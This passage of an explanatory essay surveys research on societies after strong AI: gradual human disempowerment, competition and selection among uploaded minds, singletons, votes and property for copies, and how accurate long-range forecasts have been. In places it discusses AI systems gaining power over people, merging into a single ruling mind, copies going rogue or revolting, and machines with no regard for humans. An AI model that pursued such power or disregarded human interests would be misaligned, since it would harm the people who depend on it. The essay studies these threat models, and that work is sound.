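This can happen without any AI system plotting against people. A company that keeps people in charge loses customers to a faster rival, and a country that does so may fall behind its enemies. Young people see that machines will soon do a job and stop training for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have so far depended on having enough living followers, which limited the damage they could do. That limit disappears if machines can also create and spread ideas.

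People might try to use one institution to control another, for example by having the state share out the profits from AI, but this gives the state more power over them. If the state paid everyone $30,000 a year out of taxes on AI companies, citizens who angered the government would risk losing their income, and the government would no longer depend on them for revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people remain rich, but their share of the economy shrinks and they no longer decide what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they cannot afford food or energy, because machines use the land and power stations more profitably.

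Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has lived well on oil for decades and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Voters may also keep their power after they stop working, as pensioners do today, though pensioners are protected partly by younger workers who expect to grow old. The comparison with rentier states makes the mechanism plausible, but no state has ever been able to do without people altogether.

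*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts also assume technology keeps advancing while people gradually lose power. That may not be possible, because chip factories depend on stable laws, long supply chains and peace between several countries. Political decay could therefore slow AI down before machines replace everyone.

### Results that survive a change of institutions

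Some economists share Kulveit's worry. One who replied to him agreed that questioning the discipline's basic assumptions is very hard because reviewers dislike unfamiliar models. Another reader asked for an example of a conclusion that fails once AI systems become consumers or start to shape what people want, and doubted that the predictions of explosive growth and a shrinking labour share would fail. Others pointed out that most models also assume strong competition, although a few companies might control the hardware.

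The economist Korinek, whom Kulveit credited with avoiding these mistakes, accepts much of the criticism. He argues that no economic law guarantees human work an important role. Before industrialization, land was scarce and workers were plentiful, so landowners held most of the power. Industrialization made workers scarce, and their wages rose. He thinks an economy could run without human workers or human customers, so he wants governments to move taxes from wages to consumption, and eventually to the accumulation of AI capital. But this remedy needs a state that still wants to help its citizens, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that it would.

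The limit on wages holds under most institutions. An employer has no reason to pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the job equally well, whether the employer is a human, a government or an AI system. A monopoly that overcharged for computing power would raise the limit, and a law that reserved certain jobs for people would remove it for those jobs.

The prediction that labour's share of income will fall also still holds, provided that machines do all the essential work, whether pensioners, one company or the machines themselves own the computers. But a law could recreate a weak link that technology had removed. If every power station had to employ a licensed human operator, and nobody could get round the rule, operators could become so scarce that much of the economy's income went to them.

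Fast growth needs somebody to reinvest the output and enough order to build factories, but it does not need human owners or customers. Korinek suggests estimating its speed from how long robots and server farms would take to double their own number. If AIs were the owners, they might reinvest even more than people do, while war or a worldwide ban could stop growth. The usual link between growth and human welfare would break, because a larger economy might mostly serve machines.

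Restrepo's guarantee that workers as a group will not lose is much weaker. It depends on workers being free to leave and produce as before, with land, energy and a state that lets them keep what they make. Forecasts that people will live comfortably on dividends or public payments also depend on politics. In the example with 99,000 units of computing power, 100 people who owned all the computers equally would each receive almost $5 million a year on top of their wages. If someone else owned the computers, each person would have only the $50,000 wage, which might not be enough to live on if demand from machines drove up the price of food and housing.

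## Whether competition or choice shapes the outcome

People's livelihoods after strong AI depend on who owns the computers and whether anyone can control how minds multiply. If thousands of companies and governments copy minds freely, a forecaster can expect the kinds that multiply fastest to predominate, even if nobody wanted that. If a single world authority licenses every copy, it may refuse to license those kinds, so the forecaster has to find out what the authority wants.

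Hanson predicts low wages on the assumption that competition shapes the outcome. Under Bostrom's track hypothesis, a civilisation instead ends up where its most influential agents want it to go. The same technology can therefore lead to opposite results. For example, an upload who never takes a day off might have a million copies under open competition but none under an authority that dislikes drudgery.

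### How selection would work on uploads

In 1994 Hanson argued that copying would make evolution a powerful force on human values again. Evolution works slowly among people today. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century. If one person in a million belonged to such a group, all its children stayed in it and couples outside it had two children each, the group would need about nine generations, or 230 years, to make up half the population. By then the economy and culture would have changed so much that other traits might be an advantage.

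Uploads could do this much faster. If one upload in a million copied itself every month and the rest every two months, the fast copiers would make up half the population after 40 months. Copies also start with exactly the values of the original, whereas children often reject their parents' values.

Hanson expected falling wages to select first for people who value life even when it is hard or short. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with flexible values, who would be the most likely to repay their loans. In the long run, selection would favour the traits that earned a line of copies the highest return. Uploads who disliked copying themselves would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth, and so would uploads who made copies for company and could not earn back the cost. Hanson therefore expected uploads to give up luxuries that did not make them more productive,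 but not to become as poor as possible. They would probably also stop raising children, since a trained adult copy would be cheaper.

Attitudes to death would change too. A copy might cost $1,000 to run and have a one in ten chance of earning $20,000, but otherwise run out of money and end. An upload who regards that ending as death will refuse to make the copy, while one who regards it as no worse than forgetting a drunken party will make it and, on average, double her money.

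Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two darker possibilities. In one, uploads hire specialised programs to do their accounts, choose their words and eventually run their personal lives. Uploads who still do these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals, until there may be no complete minds left, and perhaps nobody who feels anything. In the other, workers are still conscious but do only repetitive work, because play, art and friendship no longer give a competitive advantage. Bostrom considered whether art and play might survive as a way to show off, as a peacock's tail does, but doubted it because an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly. He argued that past progress gives no assurance that evolution will keep producing things people value, but did not claim that either scenario would happen.

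*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) argues that selection would favour groups of copies whose members willingly die for the group. Such a group could save an upload at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy an hour later. Shulman estimated that this could multiply output on short tasks severalfold. Members of the group would agree to be deleted, whereas an upload who cared about her own survival would try to escape. Some people already hold views that would make deletion easier to accept. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. In a seminar that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent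 programs in general.

Hanson expects thrifty workers who are still recognisably human, Shulman expects self-sacrificing groups, and Bostrom thinks the winners may not be conscious. They differ because nobody knows which kind of mind would be most productive once people can copy minds and take them apart. A forecaster can predict that the most productive kind will spread, but not what it will be like.

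### The conditions selection needs

Selection changes a population only if its members vary, copies inherit the differences, the process has enough time and nobody effectively controls who copies.

People's tastes will almost certainly vary. Bostrom thought that some people alive today would copy themselves many times and gladly give up leisure. A society would have to ban experiments and personal change to screen them all out and stop anyone else from developing such tastes later.

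The habit of copying fast can spread even if it is not inherited perfectly. In the example above, the fast copiers double every month while the others grow by about 41%, so the fast copiers would spread from a tiny minority as long as fewer than 29% of them lost the habit each month. An exact copy starts with the habit, so only later experience could remove it.

Time is a greater problem for the forecast. Hanson expects the upload era to last a year or two by human clocks, so a process that takes 40 months would not finish. It would finish if the fast copiers started as one in a thousand uploads, cutting the time to 20 months, or if uploads copied themselves every few days. Otherwise, new kinds of mind might arrive before selection among uploads was complete.

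Bostrom pointed out that a group can keep everything it owns and still become a tiny part of a growing population. A retired couple with a house and some stocks might live comfortably among a trillion uploads. They would lose the house only if somebody seized it, outbid them for necessities or changed the law. It is therefore safer to predict that such a group's share of the population will shrink than that the group will die out.

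The condition about control is the most uncertain. A government could tax the most ruthless kinds of copying and subsidise minds that make time for friendship and art. Bostrom argued that this would fail in the long run unless the whole world did it. Take two countries of equal size, one whose economy doubles every month and one that protects leisure and doubles every month and a half. After a year, the first is 16 times as large as the second. At growth rates of 3% and 2% a year, the same gap would take more than 280 years to open. The slower country's leaders could foresee this, so they might abandon the policy before their country fell behind.

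### How someone could take control

A singleton could be a dictatorship, but Bostrom's examples also include a democratic world government, a stable alliance of the leading powers and even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. A singleton could allow most kinds of competition and forbid only those that threatened its constitution. Bostrom thought better surveillance and lie detection might make one easier to create, and that a series of disasters might persuade countries to try. He also noted that people have formed larger and larger political units over thousands of years.

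Shulman thought loyal copies would make it easier still for a government to keep control. Rulers normally worry that their police and officials will change sides. A government of uploads could test one officer thoroughly, fill every post with copies of her and replace each copy after a short time, before its loyalties drifted. It could also assign a watcher to every resident. These methods could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

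The same method could enforce a treaty between states that distrust each other. Each state would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside a sealed computer that both states could examine. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, so they could report a violation but not pass on secrets. Afterwards each inspector would revert to an earlier saved version and forget what it had seen. A state could then let inspectors into its most secret laboratories.

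Shulman also described how competition could work through war. In his example, a first strike destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about their own lives would not accept that, but a society of interchangeable copies might, because it could use the spoils to build new computers and replace its dead with new copies. Other countries would have to take this threat seriously even if most such societies were peaceful.

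Hanson replied on his blog, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that both evolution and human history show strong loyalty within small units, such as the cells of a body or the members of a team, and much less within large ones, such as nations. He thought maintaining shared values would take a lot of resources, because the parts of any large system adapt to different conditions and drift apart. Constantly restoring copies from one original would also discard what they had learned. If one copy spends a year learning French tax law and another learns shipping law, there may be no way to merge them into one lawyer who knows both. Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits with fewer resources. He concluded that organisations of uploads might be somewhat larger than today's firms, but he saw no reason for them to cover the world.

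This is a strong reply to the claim that competition by itself will produce one enormous loyal group. It is weaker against the inspection teams, since rival states could use them without sharing any other values. Time is a more serious problem for the teams, because states would have to agree on the treaty, build the sealed computers and learn to trust them while one side might be doubling its economy every month. Hanson also warned in 1994 that a ban on uploads without a world government would only move the work to another country, and that even a world government might miss people who hid their copies with encryption.

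Keeping the world competitive might require central power. In the LessWrong discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, one participant suggested a commission to break up any organisation that grew too large. Another replied that a commission able to overcome every local challenge would itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and the first agreed.

### Whether good values would lose

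In July 2025 David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit held a workshop on what kinds of society could be stable after strong AI. Schaeffer (2025), who was in the audience, described it in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, spoke there and gave a longer version of his talk in San Francisco that month. In the longer version, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, he assumed that human labour would eventually be uncompetitive. But people who can no longer do useful work might own AI systems that compete on their behalf, much as a parent can hire a guard stronger than she is to protect her children. The remaining question is whether systems that serve good aims would lose to those that serve other aims.

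Carlsmith distinguished arms races from competition with agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so they have a reason to agree on limits if each can check the other. But some agents might be what he called "locusts", a word he came to regret. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. One could bargain with a machine that wanted paperclips, because it would rather keep the galaxy, but not with a locust, which has no wish to slow down.

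Good agents could also be at a disadvantage for more ordinary reasons, such as refusing to lie or having to protect fragile human bodies. Liberal societies have often been more successful than dictatorships over the past century, but Carlsmith thought that was limited evidence, given the short period and how many political arrangements remain untried.

He concluded that the best futures would probably need some limits on competition, at least to restrain locusts, but that such limits were also frightening. A government with the power to stop every dangerous mind from growing could also stop criticism, experiment and change. He thought an unrestrained world might still have value, since even locusts would have to build spaceships and solve hard problems, and might be conscious.

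Answering a question, Carlsmith said that competitiveness may not be a single scale, because a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. This weakens any forecast based on selection. If type A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a forecaster could know the result of every contest and still not know which type will be most common in a given year.

The number of competitors may also matter. At the same workshop, Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied that under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete, the outcome can be stable and still preserve citizens' welfare, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. The organisers' own *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, however, said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible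 future in which human interests are respected.

### Cooperation as a product of competition

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful account at the follow-up workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He argued, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, that competition produced the human values that people fear it will destroy. Friendship helps animals survive because friends help one another in trouble, and anger helps because it leads them to punish cheats. AI systems that had to live with one another might develop something similar.

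He also doubted that one type would take over. Many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean. When one species becomes common, others gain from specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

In an example from game theory, two firms each earn $3 million a month if both honour their contract and $1 million if both cheat. A firm that cheats an honest partner earns $5 million that month, while the partner earns nothing. If they deal only once, cheating earns more. If the victim never trusts the cheat again, the cheat earns $5 million once and $1 million a month afterwards. Honesty then earns more if, each month, the chance that the two will deal again is above 50%. AI systems that live for centuries and never forget a betrayal could have even more reason to be honest than people do.

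According to Millidge, this requires agents to have roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, good communication and long memories. Their computing power must also be limited, because an agent that could calculate exactly when cheating was safe would have no use for a rule such as "do not steal". He acknowledged that AI systems might not meet several of these conditions.

Humans would fail the first one if machines became much more powerful. In the example, the victim can punish a cheat by ending a partnership worth $2 million a month to the cheat. A person with nothing to sell cannot do this. A commenter under the transcript accepted that machines might develop trust and affection, but saw no reason to be confident that these would extend to humans or that the machines would be conscious. He compared such a world to one that contained only companies, which can keep their promises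 without anyone being there to benefit. Millidge's argument therefore gives good reason to expect that competing AI systems would have reputations, alliances and punishments for cheats, but little reason to expect that they would be kind to people.

Millidge was also not certain that competition would last. One reason ancient Egypt did not conquer the world is that a pharaoh had to send generals who might rebel. An AI system could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Cooperating minds might then merge into larger ones until only one was left. Distance limits this, because a message to the nearest star takes more than four years, and a distant copy could begin to work for itself, a danger Millidge called "mind cancer". On Earth, messages take a fraction of a second, so distance would not prevent a singleton.

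### Votes for copies

People can predict quite precisely how copying would put pressure on the law. Suppose a country with 10 million human voters also gave every upload a vote. If a woman there had 1,000 copies of herself and their number doubled every month, there would be 128,000 copies after seven months, which might be enough to decide a close election. There would be 8.2 million after 13 months and 16.4 million after 14, more than all the other voters together.

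This would require cheap hardware. By the LessWrong memo's estimate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads, so the thousand copies could double only once. But at $22,000 a year, the figure from the lawyer example, a copy costs about $60 a day. If someone could create voters on the morning of an election and end them that night, ten million votes would cost about $600 million. Requiring voters to have existed for a year would raise the price to $220 billion.

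Lawmakers could respond in several ways.

| Rule | Copies' share of the vote after 14 months | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each mind | 62% | The copies of one woman can choose the government. |
| One vote for each original person, shared by all copies | 0.00001% | Copies who have lived apart for decades still share one vote. |
| No votes for uploads | 0% | Most of the country's inhabitants cannot vote. |
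| A limit of 1,000 copies, each with a vote | 0.01% | The state has to find secret copies. |

Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, but that a large family of copies would at least find it easy to choose a representative in parliament. Lawmakers could also give less weight to voters who are very similar, but a candidate could get around this by making copies that have different hobbies but the same politics.

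A country cannot keep free copying, equal votes for all minds and a lasting human majority at the same time. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* (Mathers, 2022) reports that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom also concluded that people would have to give up or modify democracy, or accept becoming a tiny minority of voters. This conflict follows from arithmetic, which doesn't determine which of the three a country would give up. Competition between countries would tend to favour free copying, because more workers mean faster growth. It would have much less effect on voting rights, since an economy can grow whether or not its workers can vote. Under a singleton, even free copying would depend on what the rulers wanted.

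The same arithmetic limits public payments. A fund of $220 billion a year could give each of the country's 10 million humans $22,000. If the 16.4 million copies had an equal claim, each human or copy would get about $8,300, well below the cost of running an upload. Bostrom pointed out in 2004 that no realistic growth rate could sustain a guaranteed income for minds that reproduce without limit. One can therefore predict that a state would have to restrict either the payments or the copying, but not which it would choose.

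### Punishment and property

If one of the thousand copies steals a million dollars and then deletes itself, a court can no longer punish the thief. The court might consider when the others split off, because a copy made the day after the theft remembers committing it, while one made a year earlier does not. But the earlier copy has nearly the same character and might have done the same thing.

Hanson proposed fining all the copies together, which would avoid having to choose between them. In 1994 he called this workable, though perhaps not the best solution, and added that the family of copies could insure itself against the fine. A fine of a million dollars would cost each of a thousand copies $1,000, and an insurer could offer lower premiums to families that watched their members. Collective punishment is harder to defend for murder, because imprisoning the whole family would punish 999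 people who had killed nobody. Punishing only the killer might not deter a copy who expected to stop existing that evening anyway. If copying becomes common, courts will need a new definition of the offender, but the technology does not determine which one they will adopt.

Contracts raise a similar difficulty. Hanson proposed in his reply to Shulman that a copy could agree to the terms of its life before it existed, including that it would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. The copy would have the original's memory of agreeing, but on its last day it might still want to live. Courts today would not enforce a contract that required a tenant to die when the rent ran out. Enforcing such a contract against a copy that had changed its mind would mean ordering someone's death, but refusing to enforce it would make lenders less willing to pay for copies.

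In 1994 Hanson advised against treating uploads as property, as owners might want to, and against taxing them especially heavily, because segregated groups are more likely to revolt. He wrote that short people do not rise up against tall people partly because some of their best friends are tall. But if Shulman is right about loyal copies, they could organise a revolt much more easily than short people can, which makes the comparison too reassuring. If voters insisted on doing something, Hanson preferred a moderate tax on copying to a ban, with the money going to people who had lost their wages. He admitted that this would take money from copies who were each poor and give it to people who were relatively rich.

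### Sharing resources with digital minds

A law that gave uploads full equality could also be disastrous for humans. In *Sharing the world with digital minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) considered digital minds whose claims to resources would be much stronger than any human's. Some might be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than a person from the same resources. If a kilowatt-hour gives such a mind a week of intense happiness, a government trying to maximise total happiness would give it nearly all the electricity. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, Mathers objected that Shulman and Bostrom sometimes confuse this with the argument that ordinary digital minds would have strong collective claims because there would be so many of them. A legal limit on copying would weaken these collective claims but not those of super-beneficiaries.

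Shulman and Bostrom suggested a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total well-being would lose almost nothing by accepting it. Humans could also do very well, because an economy with digital minds might become enormous. If output grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what the world produces today.

Critics doubt that lawmakers can adapt human rights so neatly. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that the basic concepts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights may not survive an intelligence explosion, and criticizes a later paper by Bostrom and Shulman for trying to preserve the declaration's spirit. A right to one's own thoughts, for example, is hard to apply to minds that exchange parts with one another.

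The compromise might not require a singleton. If some owners in an economy that doubled every month gave humans 0.01% of their output and otherwise grew as fast as their rivals, a rival who gave nothing would need more than 500 years to become twice their size. Competition would therefore eliminate such a small gift very slowly. A greater danger to humans would be a rival strong enough to take their share by force.

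## How well long-range forecasts have done

Nobody can yet test a forecast about votes for copies or the wages of uploads. But researchers have checked some past forecasts that looked thirty or more years ahead. In the more generous studies, about half of the predictions about new technology came true. Predictions about its effects on society did worse.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred inventions

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast from 1 (remarkable and fulfilled) to 5 (absurd). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which he counted as accurate.

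The experts rated the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers among the highest, and those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the lowest. In Albright's summary, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. He advised forecasters to look for technologies that keep getting better and cheaper, because falling costs let more people experiment, which keeps the trend going. AI is such a technology today, so forecasts of its capabilities may be more accurate than the average technology forecast.

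Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better than 45%. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, meaning probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given each item on the first list a chance above 83%, but fewer than half came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considered weaker readings of their claim but concluded that they were hugely overconfident. He couldn't say whether 45% was a good score for the time, because nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

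### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people who are famous for something else predict the future, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* used the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases, Clarke was right 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%.

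In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted the same year that satellites would let someone conduct business as well from Tahiti as from London. Of Heinlein's 17 most daring predictions with a clear result, only one was right. Some of his correct predictions were that something would not happen, such as time travel, and these reveal little about how people will live.

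Karnofsky called the overall record "fine". He was not neutral, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history and wanted to answer people who dismiss all such claims. But he published the full list of predictions, and Arb offered to pay anyone who found a mistake.

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu judged a different group much more harshly. He chose them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people he already knew to be good or bad. The business speaker Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu could not score several others because their predictions were too vague or mostly about dates still to come.

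Luu thought these futurists failed because they applied one big idea, usually exponential growth, to subjects they did not understand. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year. Luu put the actual annual gain at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. When the ten years were over, Kurzweil kept his method and moved the date, and by 2016 he was predicting the same thing for 2029.

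For comparison, Luu looked at people who were not on the list. The programmer Steve Yegge was right about half the time. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s correctly expected web browsers to become a platform for other software, more important than any operating system. Luu attributed their success to detailed knowledge of the subject. He acknowledged choosing them from memory, which favours people remembered for being right. Yegge also mostly forecast only five to ten years ahead, so his score is weak evidence about forecasts for 2080.

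Bryan Caplan, who criticised Hanson's account of upload workers, reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly bets against other people's rash predictions. This is a good way to win bets but a poor way to foresee a great change, because he would bet on one only once it was very likely.

### Why the scorers disagree

Scorers disagree widely about Kurzweil's record. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis gave him 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked the list Diamandis cited and scored it at 7%. Karnofsky relies on two other assessments, which cover predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

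Part of the disagreement is about what counts as correct. Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that most people would buy their groceries online by 2010. If a tenth of shoppers did so in 2010 and far more did by 2025, one scorer might give credit for the right direction, while another would call the prediction false. Karnofsky counts "weakly true" predictions together with true ones, but Luu objects that they are false as written.

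Arb classed 48 of Clarke's 325 predictions as ambiguous or near misses, so his score ranges from 40% if all of these count as wrong to 54% if they all count as right. This wide range still cannot explain the gap between Clarke and Kaku, so the choice of people and predictions must matter too. Professional futurists have a reason to make many striking predictions, because they can advertise the successes later. One who is right 4% of the time will have twenty successes to quote after 500 predictions.

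Vague wording makes forecasts even harder to judge. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. That forecast is easy to check, and it was only about 4% too high. But Albright's experts disagreed about Kahn and Wiener's forecast of "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could mean many things. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting* (2019), Muehlhauser added that old forecasts rarely state how confident the forecaster was, and that the information needed to check them is sometimes hard to find.

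In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to repeat a small part of Arb's work. The model extracted predictions from one newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of these matched predictions in Arb's data, and seven of the ten received the same score. Where the scores differed, the model's were generally harsher. The agreement may be overstated, because Spicer adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's.

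### Inventions and their effects

Hanson's predictions about wages and Shulman's about loyal copies concern the effects of an invention, so the scores for inventions alone are not the best guide to them. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined predictions Americans made in those years. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

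Karnofsky's figures allow a similar comparison. Arb marked the predictions that were purely about what technology could do; the rest were about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The table leaves out ambiguous cases.

| Writer | Correct about technology | Correct about economic and cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
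| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did worse at predicting effects. The totals depend heavily on Clarke, and the predictions about effects may have been bolder or harder to score, but the result agrees with Wise's.

To predict an invention's effects, a forecaster has to know how people will use it as well as whether it will exist. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would become much cheaper. He concluded that households would have many of them, but families with mobile phones have little use for extra lines. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, gave another example from the Hudson Institute's forecasts. Automated grocery stores had become feasible, he wrote, "but we don't want them". Since then, supermarkets have installed self-service checkouts and many people order food online, so the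 forecast was partly right but decades early.

The low score for effects may exaggerate the difficulty of a conditional forecast such as Hanson's. If a writer predicted that cheap fusion power would move factories to the coast, and nobody built a fusion plant, the scorer marks the effect as wrong. A forecaster who was right about half of all inventions, and about 70% of the effects of those that arrived, would score 35% on effects, the same as the three writers. Hanson assumes that uploads exist, so he only has to get their effects right. The 70% is a guess, because none of these scorers rated effects separately for the inventions that arrived.

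Scorers also disagree about whether expertise helps. Luu found that accurate forecasters understood their subjects in depth, but Wise found that specific expertise made no difference and general technical expertise made very little. Luu's experts worked at the companies building the technology and could see how people used it. Staff at AI companies may differ from outside experts in a similar way today, though they also have more reason to be optimistic.

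### Forecasts of borders and nuclear weapons

In most of these studies, scorers could only mark a prediction right or wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected forecasts with probabilities attached, some of them for 25 years ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how those forecasts turned out.

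In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people much the same question and also asked about changes in national borders. Some were experts on these subjects and the others were educated generalists. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues used the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On nuclear weapons, the experts averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. When experts gave a country more than an even chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. On borders,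 the experts averaged 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

The nuclear experts even beat a formula that always gave the true average rate of change, a figure nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. In *Superforecasting*, which Luu quotes, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious. The later study shows this was too pessimistic for at least one subject.

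But the study is small. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were nuclear experts, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Nearly two-thirds of the answers were zero, partly because the scale offered nothing between zero and 10%. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they describe their questions as easy ones from "a placid period of history". Forecasting the growth of an upload population that doubles every month would be very different.

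### Vinge's predictions in late 2026

Forecasts of superhuman machines have missed their dates before. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so he named dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

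That leaves a little over four years. Machines now outdo most professionals at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but they don't far exceed the best people in nearly every field, so the event Vinge meant has not happened. It may still happen within his window. In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 as users' estimate for the first general AI system, less than two years after the window closes. Even if the date proves wrong by a few years, Vinge will have been much closer than Good.

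Vinge was less accurate about how superhuman intelligence would be reached. In 1993 he thought that improving human intelligence through computers, networks and links to the brain was very likely a much easier way to reach it than AI alone. Since then, AI has advanced far more than brain implants have. A person who works with a language model could count as an improved human, which would support Vinge's view, but the model does a growing share of the work.

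Vinge expected that if no singularity were coming, hardware performance would begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design of better hardware. Single processors stopped getting faster at their old rate during that decade, but engineers made many processors work together, which suited the calculations that neural networks need. The total computing power available for AI kept growing, so this sign did not appear in the form he described.

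Vinge listed lasting technological unemployment as one sign that a singularity is coming. It has not appeared so far, though entry-level workers may be finding fewer openings. He gave no separate date for this sign, so if it first appeared in 2029 it would still fit his forecast, but it would come too late to be much use as a warning.

Vinge's most impressive prediction is the signpost he named in 1998, software made by methods closer to biology. He thought "animal terms" might suit the most powerful systems within ten or fifteen years, that is, by 2008 or 2013. According to Luu, several people at Google were urging the company in 2012 to invest heavily in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Companies now make all leading AI systems this way. Vinge also expected people to trust such systems with their lives, as they had long trusted working animals, and driverless taxis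 now rely partly on trained networks.

Scorers could disagree about this prediction as they do about Kurzweil's. Karnofsky would probably count it as correct. A scorer as strict as Luu might object that the most powerful systems of 2013 were still mostly ordinary software, and that "animal terms" is vague. Either way, the prediction was about technology. Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee life after superhuman minds is still untested, because no such minds exist.

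### Hanson's condition

In 1994 Hanson thought uploads might come before strong AI because computers would match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence. Making an upload would be like moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can do this without understanding the whole program, as long as she knows the language it is written in. For a brain, that would mean knowing how each small part responds to its inputs.

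Hanson was right that powerful hardware would come first. One of today's leading AI chips can do roughly as many simple calculations a second as he thought a brain needs, although it has far too little memory to hold one. He was also right that nobody would write a human-level mind by hand. But he considered only two ways to get such a mind, designing one or copying one. AI companies found a third way, training networks on huge amounts of human writing, which didn't require them to understand how people think or to scan anyone's brain.

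The condition that uploads come before strong AI has not strictly failed, because neither has clearly arrived. But for uploads to come first now, AI would have to stall for decades or progress in emulation would have to speed up enormously. Most of Hanson's predictions about the families, friendships and religion of uploads will therefore probably remain untested for a long time, perhaps forever.

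### Recent forecasts of AI

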